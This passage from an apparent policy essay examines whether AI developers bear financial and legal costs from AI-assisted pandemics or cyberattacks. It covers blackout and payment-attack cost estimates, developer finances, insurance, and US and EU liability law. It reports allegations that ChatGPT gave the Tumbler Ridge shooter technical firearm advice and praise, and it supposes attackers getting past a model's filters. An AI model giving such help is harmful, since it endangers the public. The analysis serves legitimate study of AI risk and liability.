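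The best-known scenario is *Business Blackout* (2015), published by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, with the University of Cambridge. Hackers spend months getting malware into the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States, then make 50 generators destroy themselves. In 15 states and Washington, DC, 93 million people lose power, some for less than a day and others for weeks. The blackout does not reach San Francisco. Lloyd's put the loss to the US economy at $243 billion over five years, and at more than $1 trillion in a version with 100 wrecked generators. It called the attack improbable but technologically possible. The estimate depends on the hackers destroying the generators, which no attacker has done on anything like this scale.

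GovAI, an AI policy research institute, offers a more recent scenario. In the passages Snyder quotes, a week-long blackout affects 100 million people and costs $100 billion, but the analysts consider smaller attacks more likely. The cost is about $143 per person per day, well over half of average daily US output per head, which seems reasonable for a week in which most work stops. The estimate is lower than the Lloyd's figure mainly because Lloyd's assumes broken machinery and counts losses over several years.

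An attack on payments could reach every insider at once, because no grid boundary would contain it. In 2023 Lloyd's and Cambridge modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, or about 0.6% of world output in that period, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity. The central estimate would mean a serious recession for some countries and an unpleasant few years for insiders, but it is far from the collapse that the shared-fate argument needs. Theft alone would not have this effect. When hackers took about $6.3 billion of digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the company replaced 98% of them within two days, according to Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026*.

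A much darker prediction is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the national grid. This claim goes back to a 2008 congressional hearing about electromagnetic pulses, which can burn out electronics over a wide area. A congressman had taken the figure from a novel, and the chairman of an expert commission agreed that it was in the right range. Nobody has supported it with a published model. A year without power may still kill a large share of the population, including many insiders, since cities cannot feed themselves, but it is doubtful whether hackers could keep the power off for that long.

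There is good evidence that states can get into many utilities and stay there. In February 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. But hidden access doesn't ensure that an intruder can sustain an attack. Once an attack causes an outage, engineers disconnect the network, switch to manual control and start looking for the intruder, who may get only one good attempt. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) reports that in July 2026, American, British, Australian and Canadian agencies advised operators to prepare for such attacks by isolating their vital systems from other networks.

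Ukraine is the most informative case. Russia has more experience of hacking power grids than any other country, and since 2022 it has had strong reasons to cut Ukraine's power, yet it has caused the long blackouts with missiles and drones. This suggests that a lasting blackout requires physical destruction, which hackers have rarely achieved. It does not prove that a longer cyberattack is impossible elsewhere, because Ukrainian engineers are unusually well practised at recovering from cyberattacks and Russia may have found missiles simpler once it was at war. To cause a lasting blackout, a criminal gang with a capable AI model would need to damage machinery in several regions at the same time and keep doing so while thousands of engineers worked against it, which no publicly known attack has come close to doing.

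## Would AI companies lose money in a pandemic or a large outage?

An attack could make AI insiders poorer without harming them directly, and this financial loss is *B* in the formula for expected loss. Much of an insider's wealth is in shares of a single company, and some insiders could not sell even if they expected the price to fall. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the seven co-founders and anyone else with more than 0.5% of the company must wait up to 365 days to sell, and most other existing holders up to 180 days. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day.

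At the IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. Suppose the pandemic imagined at the start would permanently reduce the value of a company that size by 30%, or $450 billion. The $100 million safeguard, which cut the chance of the pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point, would then be worth $450 million to shareholders, compared with $1 million for the insiders' own physical safety. Even a 7% fall in value would be enough to justify the safeguard's cost. Small shareholders have the same reason to want it as large ones, because they all pay and benefit in proportion to their shares.

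The shared-fate argument could therefore be much stronger for wealth than for health, but only if a pandemic would make the company less valuable. COVID-19 made most of the largest technology companies more valuable.

### Technology companies during COVID-19

Share prices fell at first. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, lost about 30%. But the Nasdaq finished 2020 up 44% and gained another 21% in 2021. The table shows changes by calendar year, except for Zoom's revenue, which covers years ending the following January.

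| Company | Revenue, 2020 | Revenue, 2021 | Share price, 2020 | Share price, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +38% | +22% | +76% | +2% |
| Microsoft | +14% | +21% | +41% | +51% |
| Alphabet (Google's owner) | +13% | +41% | +31% | +65% |
| Facebook (now Meta) | +22% | +37% | +33% | +23% |
| Zoom | +326% | +55% | +396% | −45% |

Remote work raised demand because companies suddenly needed software to do what they had done in offices. Daily users of Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging program, rose from 32 million in mid-March 2020 to 75 million by the end of April. Businesses that had kept their files on office computers started renting cloud storage. People also shopped more online, and advertisers moved online too.

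Low interest rates added to the rise in share prices. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth 61 cents today at an interest rate of 5% and 74 cents at 3%, so a rate cut helps companies most when their profits are far in the future. When rates rose in 2022, the Nasdaq fell by a third, and Zoom's shares ended the year back at their pre-pandemic price. A government fighting inflation might not cut rates in a future pandemic.

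An AI company could gain from remote work as Microsoft did, particularly if employers used its models to cover for sick staff. But its customers can cut their spending quickly. Anthropic warns investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Online advertisers can likewise stop buying at any time, and in the second quarter of 2020 they cut back enough to reduce Alphabet's revenue by 2%, its first ever fall. Alphabet still made a profit of about $7 billion that quarter.

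### How much money the developers need

OpenAI and Anthropic have no such cushion of profit. The table gives the latest figures for each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion (press reports) |
| Latest quarterly operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion (press reports) |
| Cash at the end of September | $131.8 billion | Over $100 billion (press reports) |
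| Cash burn expected | None given | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 (unnamed sources) |
| Computing costs ahead | $895.4 billion committed, nearly all for computing | $856 billion planned |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings with the US financial regulator. OpenAI does not publish accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) gives OpenAI's revenue and cash balance. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, takes the operating loss from the Financial Times. The cash-burn forecast comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found the computing plan in an investor presentation. The plan had grown by $256 billion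 since February.

Anthropic's IPO made it much safer financially. The IPO and an accompanying private sale raised $107.3 billion, more than the $69.8 billion of its commitments that fall due within a year. Adding the cash it held in September brings the total to about $239 billion, before fees and any spending since. Anthropic could therefore survive a year without borrowing or selling shares, but it would need far higher revenue to meet its commitments for the next decade.

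OpenAI could less easily absorb a loss of revenue. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites The Information's report that the company expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027. Burning another $40 billion would bring its spending to about $145 billion. If a shock held its 2027 revenue at $52 billion, four times what it expects for the last quarter of 2026, and it cut no costs, it would burn $93 billion that year and use up $100 billion in about 13 months. In practice, the money would last longer because OpenAI would postpone projects and need less computing power to serve fewer customers.

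A company that spends more than it earns has to raise money from investors every year or two, and a pandemic may make them unwilling just when the money runs out, whereas a profitable company can scale back its plans and wait. OneWeb, a British satellite company, filed for bankruptcy in March 2020 after talks with its main investor, SoftBank, collapsed in the market turmoil. It had put 74 satellites into orbit but needed many more before it could sell internet access widely. People working from home were just beginning to need better connections when it failed.

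Raising money in a crisis can also be expensive. In April 2020, Airbnb borrowed $2 billion, some of it at an interest rate of about 10%. It also gave lenders the right to buy shares at a price that valued the company at $18 billion, down from $31 billion in 2017. A company of OpenAI's size that sold $40 billion of new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would give up about 3% of the business. If the valuation had fallen by 80%, the same sale would give up about 14%. Even a temporary crash therefore causes existing owners a permanent loss if their company has to raise money during it.

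Investors were already hesitating in late 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI shares, higher borrowing costs and companies delaying their listings. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. Tom's Hardware, citing people quoted by the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had raised only about $15 billion of the $20 billion it sought. In 2020 the US central bank reopened the bond market within weeks by promising to buy companies' debt, but AI companies cannot count on such a quick rescue.

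AI companies may be able to cut some of their spending commitments. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that some of Anthropic's computing agreements are conditional, so it may spend less. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an earlier contract with SpaceX that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, though the companies have since changed their arrangements. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready.

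### Data centres and chips

Data centres usually have batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators with fuel for a day or two, after which they depend on fuel deliveries. If the power fails, a developer can pause training and resume later from a saved copy of the model, but customers who need answers immediately may use another provider.

Anthropic has little spare computing capacity to draw on in an outage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that it had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term computing when demand exceeded its supply. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic also warns that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one.

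Even so, a local outage would cost little compared with the company's value. Anthropic earned about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. If a site supporting a tenth of its sales went offline for a week, it would lose about $129 million, less than 1% of the quarter's revenue. The loss would be larger if customers left for good, or if several sites failed at the same time. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that most of Anthropic's data centres are in the United States, although it is adding capacity abroad.

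Some of the sites Anthropic uses have their own gas power plants, so they can run without the grid as long as gas arrives. Others may lose power even when the grid is working, because Texas can disconnect large users in an emergency. SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu* reports both points from Anthropic's prospectus. But a power outage can also reduce the gas supply. In the Texas storm of February 2021, gas production fell by almost half, partly because wells and pipelines had lost electricity.

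If a supplier's data centre stops, the AI company usually stops paying for the missing capacity but may be unable to claim lost profits. Contracts often contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from its obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Oracle invoked such a clause in September 2026 over a New Mexico campus meant to serve OpenAI, after local opposition and regulatory setbacks made it hard to secure power, according to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. A fall in demand can be worse for the AI company than an outage, because the company still has to pay for the working data centre.

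Chip supply is more concentrated than electricity supply. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Anthropic lists power failures, natural disasters and tension with China among the events that could interrupt its chip supply, NDTV Profit reports. In 2018 a computer virus spread through TSMC's factories after staff installed a new machine without checking its software. TSMC took about three days to recover and at first estimated that it would lose 3% of that quarter's revenue.

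COVID-19 did not stop TSMC's factories, and the company's revenue rose by 31% in 2020. But a disease that kept TSMC's engineers at home could stop chip production for months. Chips already in data centres would still work, so AI companies' growth would slow before their existing sales fell. The chip shortage would also make existing computing capacity more valuable, which would help Google and Amazon as owners of data centres but hurt a developer that rents from them.

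### Sales to defenders

After an attack, governments and companies would want AI to help develop vaccines or repair software. OpenAI plans to widen access to its models' cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak, with looser restrictions for defenders. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic also has trusted-access programmes. An attack could turn such programmes into a substantial business.

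Vaccine research would probably add little to a large AI developer's revenue. Pfizer and Moderna together sold about $54 billion of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. If AI companies had received 5% of that, a generous guess for a research tool, they would have earned $2.7 billion, about two weeks of Anthropic's current sales. AI companies might also help for free. In March 2020, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined a consortium that gave scientists free computing time, and DeepMind published its predictions of the virus's protein structures at no charge.

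Cyber defence is a larger market because every organisation with computers needs it. The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026. If a major attack raised that by 10% and AI developers captured a quarter of the increase, they would gain $6 billion a year, about 6% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue at third-quarter rates. The 10% and the quarter are guesses. A developer without spare computing capacity would have to turn away other customers to meet this demand, so its total sales would rise by less. The demand could help a developer much more if the attackers had not used its model.

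### What interruption insurance pays for

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses while it cannot operate. A standard American policy pays only if physical damage, such as from a fire, causes the stoppage. Since 2006 many policies have also excluded losses from viruses and bacteria, and American courts rejected most claims for COVID-19 closures. The UK Supreme Court ruled more favourably for policyholders in January 2021, because some British policies covered outbreaks of disease near the premises. Such insurance would not help an AI company much if its offices and data centres stayed open but its customers spent less.

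Insurance cover for a blackout depends on where the damage happens. Many policies exclude a failure at the power company unless the buyer pays extra, and some of that extra cover excludes damage to overhead lines. A company that rents its data centres also needs cover for damage at its suppliers' sites. Payment normally starts only after a waiting period, often 12 to 72 hours, and many outages are over by then.

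Cyber insurance can pay when a hack stops a business without causing physical damage. But it usually excludes failures of the electricity grid or the wider internet, because thousands of customers could claim at once. Most policies also exclude war. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies after NotPetya, and its insurers refused, calling the attack an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in 2023, and the parties settled in 2024. Lloyd's had already told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from cyber policies starting after March 2023.

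The payout under a standard American policy equals the profit or loss the company would have made, plus the costs it still has to pay. Suppose OpenAI stopped for a quarter in which it expected $10 billion of revenue and $23.5 billion of costs. If all the costs continued, the formula would give −$13.5 billion + $23.5 billion, or $10 billion. That would replace the lost revenue, but investors would still have to fund the $13.5 billion loss OpenAI would have made anyway.

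No company is likely to find $10 billion of such cover. Parametrix estimated that insurance would pay for only 10–20% of the largest US companies' losses from the CrowdStrike failure. In Lloyd's blackout scenario, insurers pay about $21 billion of the $243 billion loss. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, though this warning was about claims against Anthropic rather than lost income.

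### Four attacks compared

The estimates below leave aside lawsuits, lost reputation and new regulation.

| Attack | Likely net effect on AI companies | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pandemic, similar to COVID-19 | Gain | Moderate for Anthropic, low for OpenAI |
| Severe pandemic that keeps essential workers at home | Very large loss | High |
| Regional blackout | Small loss | Fairly high |
| Global software attack | Loss at first, possibly a gain later | Low |

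The argument that AI companies would gain in a mild pandemic relies on one precedent, in which governments made large payments to households and businesses. OpenAI might sell more but no longer be able to raise money. In a severe pandemic, an AI company could lose the technicians, power workers and solvent customers it needs, and its shares might be of little use to its owners.

Losses from severe pandemics could outweigh gains from mild ones even if severe pandemics were much rarer. If a mild pandemic raised a company's value by 15% and a severe one wiped it out, the average effect would be a loss as long as severe cases made up more than about 13% of pandemics. The pandemic imagined at the start, with 82 million deaths, would be several times deadlier than COVID-19 and might do serious economic damage even if essential workers kept working. Shareholders therefore probably have a financial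 reason to prevent engineered pandemics, but an executive who remembers 2020 mainly as a good year for technology shares may underestimate that reason.

The effect of a global software attack is the hardest to judge. If it crashed customers' computers for a few days, AI companies would lose some sales and then find eager buyers for defensive tools. An attack on payments that caused a recession would be much worse, especially for OpenAI, because investors might go years without funding losses.

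Alphabet and Microsoft could survive any of these except perhaps the severe pandemic, since they have profitable businesses besides AI. They would still share in an AI company's losses. The Tech Portal reports that Google and Amazon each own Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the IPO price, and Anthropic has promised each of them more than $100 billion in future payments. They would lose both the shares' value and the payments if Anthropic failed, so they have a reason to rescue it in a temporary crisis, if they can still afford to.

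An investor who owns a little of every company has an even larger stake in prevention. The world's listed companies are worth more than $100 trillion. If a pandemic permanently reduced their value by 5%, the $100 million safeguard would be worth at least $5 billion to shareholders worldwide, 50 times its cost. But such investors cannot order Anthropic to adopt it. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and most of their wealth probably depends on Anthropic.

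## When would a court hold a developer liable for an attacker's crime?

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm that didn't affect its staff or sales. The threat of damages, *D* in the formula for expected loss, matters to a developer only if victims have a realistic chance of winning. Suppose a small group with one trained biologist subscribes to a commercial AI model, gets past its filters over several weeks, and uses its advice to plan the release of a pathogen in an American city. The police catch the group, and the family of a woman who died sues the developer.

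The family's most likely claim is negligence, meaning carelessness that injures somebody. Negligence is part of tort law, the rules that let injured people sue for compensation, which vary by US state. The family would have to prove that the developer owed the woman a duty of care, that it was careless, that she would have lived if it had been careful, and that the attackers' crime does not excuse the developer. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on how these rules apply to developers of general-purpose models.

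### What a developer owes to strangers

People must usually take reasonable care not to injure others, including strangers, through their own activities. They do not usually have to protect others from somebody else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, as a school has with its pupils. California's Supreme Court confirmed this distinction in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). The family would therefore argue that the developer created a danger by selling a model that gives biological advice to anyone who can get past its filters. The developer would reply that it only failed to stop a criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues are closer to the family's view because they think a developer owes care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

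Judges sometimes refuse to recognise a duty because too many people could sue. A tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the New York blackout of 1977 sued the power company. New York's highest court rejected his claim in 1985, partly because it feared ruinous liability to millions of people, even though a jury in a separate case had already found the company grossly negligent. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court ruled that employers owe no duty to prevent workers from taking COVID-19 home to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable, but feared endless claims.

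An AI developer is in a different position from those employers, who could do little about a virus that was already everywhere. But a judge who worried about endless claims in 2023 would worry far more after an engineered pandemic, so the family might have a better chance of winning if the attack killed 50 people than if it killed 50 million.

### What counts as carelessness

The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that it is careless to leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. By this test, a developer would be careless to leave out the $100 million safeguard imagined earlier, which would prevent about $34 billion of expected harm even counting only American deaths.

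Nobody could give a real jury such exact numbers. Jurors would mostly hear what other developers do and what experts recommend. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a breach of safety law or of common industry practice as strong evidence of carelessness, but obeying the regulations is usually not a complete defence. Following industry practice is usually not a complete defence either. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios. A jury could also hold AI developers to promises they have made, since California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework.

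These rules can discourage a company from investigating its own risks. An internal report that a filter often fails would help engineers repair it, but a plaintiff could also use the report to prove that managers knew about the failures. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could solve this by requiring companies to investigate and document these risks.

### Would the attack have succeeded anyway?

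Even a careless developer owes nothing if its carelessness made no difference. The family has to show that it more likely than not did. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *r*, and never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the probability that a successful attack needed the AI is:

(*r* − 1) / *r*

The result is above one half only when *r* is greater than 2. The trial of novices in a laboratory estimated *r* at 1.4, which gives 29%, so the family would lose if this were the only evidence. The top of the trial's interval, 2.62, gives 62%, and the family would win.

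This rule can excuse a developer for the help that most increases the chance of an attack. In the earlier comparison of a hundred novices with one skilled group, AI multiplied each novice's chance of success by ten and the group's by only 1.4, yet helping the group added far more to the overall chance of an attack. The probability that AI had made the difference would be 90% if a novice succeeded, but only 29% if the skilled group did.

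Evidence about the specific case can replace these averages. A chat log showing that the model found an error that had held up the biologist for a month might persuade a jury, whatever the ratio in an experiment. But the family must also show that reasonable safeguards would have stopped the model from helping. The $100 million safeguard cuts the chance of a pandemic by only a tenth, so if a pandemic happened without it, the probability that the safeguard would have prevented it is 10%. Proof that the attackers used this company's model would raise that figure, but the developer could still argue that they would otherwise have used a competitor's.

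A company can therefore be clearly careless by Hand's test and still owe no damages, because each precaution it skipped would probably not have stopped the particular attack.

### Does the attacker's crime excuse the developer?

American courts used to treat a deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the harm that followed. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse a defendant for someone else's crime only if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers would struggle to claim that bioterrorism was unforeseeable, because they test their models for that risk and publish the results.

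Judges have applied foreseeability flexibly in terrorism cases. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser they believed was in the bomb, arguing that the company could have sold a version that was harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 1998, holding that the bombers' crime was an unforeseeable intervening cause. Another appeals court reached the same result a year later in a suit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. But in 2003 a federal judge let victims of the September 11 attacks sue the airlines and Boeing, finding it foreseeable that a hijacked plane could crash and kill people on the ground.

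A developer that runs its model on its own servers resembles the airlines more than the fertiliser makers. The makers sold through dealers and had no contact with buyers after the sale, while the developer deals with the attacker throughout the planning and can refuse to help at any point. But an airline screens passengers for a small number of weapons, whereas a developer has to recognise biology questions asked for a dangerous purpose among millions of legitimate ones.

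### Aiding terrorists and selling rifles

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a different claim, that companies had knowingly helped terrorists. A gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 on behalf of the Islamic State. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the Islamic State had used the platforms for years to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

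The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They reasoned that the companies had treated the group like any other user, and that failing to remove it did not amount to consciously taking part in the attack. The relatives did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan it. The court left room for liability if a company supplied unusually dangerous goods to a terrorist group.

An AI developer's position would be worse in one respect, because its model would have written advice for the attack itself. But the developer would probably not have known about the plot, and a subscription sold to anyone who pays is the sort of ordinary service that *Taamneh* protects. The statute also covers only attacks committed, planned or authorised by an organisation that the US government has designated as terrorist, so it would usually not cover a lone attacker or a newly formed group. Most importantly,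 *Taamneh* was not a negligence case, so the family in the hypothetical could lose a claim for aiding terrorism and still win one for negligence.

The Sandy Hook lawsuit shows that a manufacturer can end up paying for a crime committed with its product. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school with a Bushmaster rifle, a brand owned by Remington. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. But in 2019 Connecticut's Supreme Court voted four to three to let the families of nine victims pursue one claim, that Remington had broken state law by advertising the rifle for military-style attacks on people. The families settled in 2022 for $73 million, all paid by insurers because Remington had gone bankrupt.

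The settlement did not establish that Remington was liable, and no jury decided whether its advertisements had influenced the gunman, whose mother had bought the rifle. AI developers have no equivalent of the gun makers' legal protection, so victims could challenge a model's safeguards directly, without relying on an exception about advertising. But few victims of an AI-assisted attack could take for granted which model the attacker had used, as the plaintiffs suing Remington could with the rifle, and few developers advertise their models for violence.

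### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability lets a victim sue over a defect in the product rather than over the maker's conduct. If the family could treat the model as a product, they would argue that its design was defective because a practical alternative, such as a better filter, would have made it safer. California law could help them considerably, because once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The developer, which has the best evidence about its filters, would then need to justify them.

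Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American courts have usually declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company she blamed for her son's suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

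Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities can make a company owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to activities such as storing explosives near homes. In a 1978 Alaskan case, thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide their theft, and the state's Supreme Court held the owners liable for damage to nearby buildings. If courts treated frontier AI like explosives, the family would not need to prove carelessness, but they would still need to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

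According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they normally stop applying strict liability to an object once its maker has sold it. The limit on sold objects fits open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but fits hosted models badly, because the developer can still monitor and withdraw them. A court that drew this line would hold developers strictly liable for hosted models but not for open-weight ones.

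### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Courts are considering some of these questions in a case about a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI acknowledges that it closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content without telling the police, and that she opened a second account. Sam Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities. No court has found OpenAI negligent or decided that ChatGPT contributed to the killings.

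Families of the Tumbler Ridge shooting victims began suing OpenAI in California in April. Their lawyers chose California because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and British Columbia's law often awards nothing to the relatives of a child killed through someone's fault, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). British Columbia's government sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. It accuses them of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province wants them to pay for a new school and, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), is also seeking punitive damages and changes to ChatGPT.

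The central allegation is that OpenAI should have called the police. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the danger credible and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The mother of an injured girl has said that 12 employees wanted to do so. OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which required a credible and imminent threat.

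In November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. They argue that they had no duty to warn anyone, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases the duty to warn on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports.

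Free speech has not always protected instructions for crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, and told reporters in April that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools for violence, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

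Causation may be as difficult to prove as duty. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes repeated conversations about making and using firearms, in which the chatbot gave technical advice and praise. If the account is accurate, it supports the claim that ChatGPT's design was unsafe, but it does not show whether Van Rootselaar would have carried out the shooting without the chatbot. For the claim about failing to warn the police, the plaintiffs have to show what officers would have done if they had received a report eight months before the shooting.

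OpenAI has also argued that the cases belong in Canada, where the police, school officials and mental-health staff are (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). British Columbia answers that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). By early December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had made no reported ruling on whether to dismiss or move the cases.

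The province could also drop its lawsuit. Its government lost an election in the autumn, and the departing attorney general publicly asked the next premier to continue the case, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). A win for OpenAI on the duty to warn would not decide the hypothetical bioterrorism case, because the family in that case complains mainly about help the model gave. A ruling that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers could defeat both cases.

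In April a federal judge refused to pause another wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT while state courts heard related cases. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that he thought claims about violence against others might end differently from claims about suicide. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was liable.

### Can victims prove that AI was involved?

Tumbler Ridge is an unusually easy case to trace, because police identified the killer the same day and OpenAI had already flagged her account. Even so, the plaintiffs have had to fight for access to the evidence. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company went to court to avoid giving certain documents to the province's privacy regulator. On 3 December, Judge Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep most of the chat logs secret. She allowed it to withhold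 only practical instructions for making weapons and one person's name, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

After a pandemic, investigators might never find the attacker. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. He was a government scientist called Bruce Ivins, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that it was not possible to determine where the spores came from using the scientific evidence alone. A contagious pathogen is even harder to trace, because the first patients may have recovered or died by the time doctors recognise it.

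If the police find the attacker, they still have to show which model helped. A hosted model's developer may have logs, but the attacker can use a false name or several accounts, and some business customers arrange for the developer to keep no record. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves the developer no logs. Unless investigators recover that computer, they may not learn that the attacker used AI. Even if they do, somebody else may have removed the model's safeguards after its release, and the developer would blame that person.

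A developer that keeps logs preserves evidence that victims can use against it, while a company that publishes its model avoids most of that risk. It would be bad if this encouraged companies to publish dangerous models. However, a company that published one without adequate testing would be easier to call careless if investigators ever traced an attack to the model.

Courts have sometimes allowed claims by victims who could not identify which company made the product that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let women sue the makers of a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, with each company paying according to its share of the market. That approach worked because the companies had sold the same drug. AI models differ in their capabilities and safeguards, so a developer's market share would be a poor estimate of its contribution to an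 attack.

Each point that victims might fail to prove reduces the damages a developer should expect to pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators have a 50% chance of identifying the attacker, then a 60% chance of showing which model helped, then a 40% chance of proving that the harm would not have happened without that help. If a court then has a 50% chance of accepting the rest of the claim, victims would win 6% of the time. The developer would expect to pay six cents for each dollar of harm, or less if it could not afford the full award.

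European law makes some of this easier. A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury and damage to private property without proving that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the victim shows that it is likely. A criminal's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the maker owes.

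The victim still has to show that the model failed to provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and the company can rebut the presumptions. The presumptions also don't help much if nobody knows which company to sue. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a power company could not use it to claim for wrecked generators. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

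### How much to rely on lawsuits

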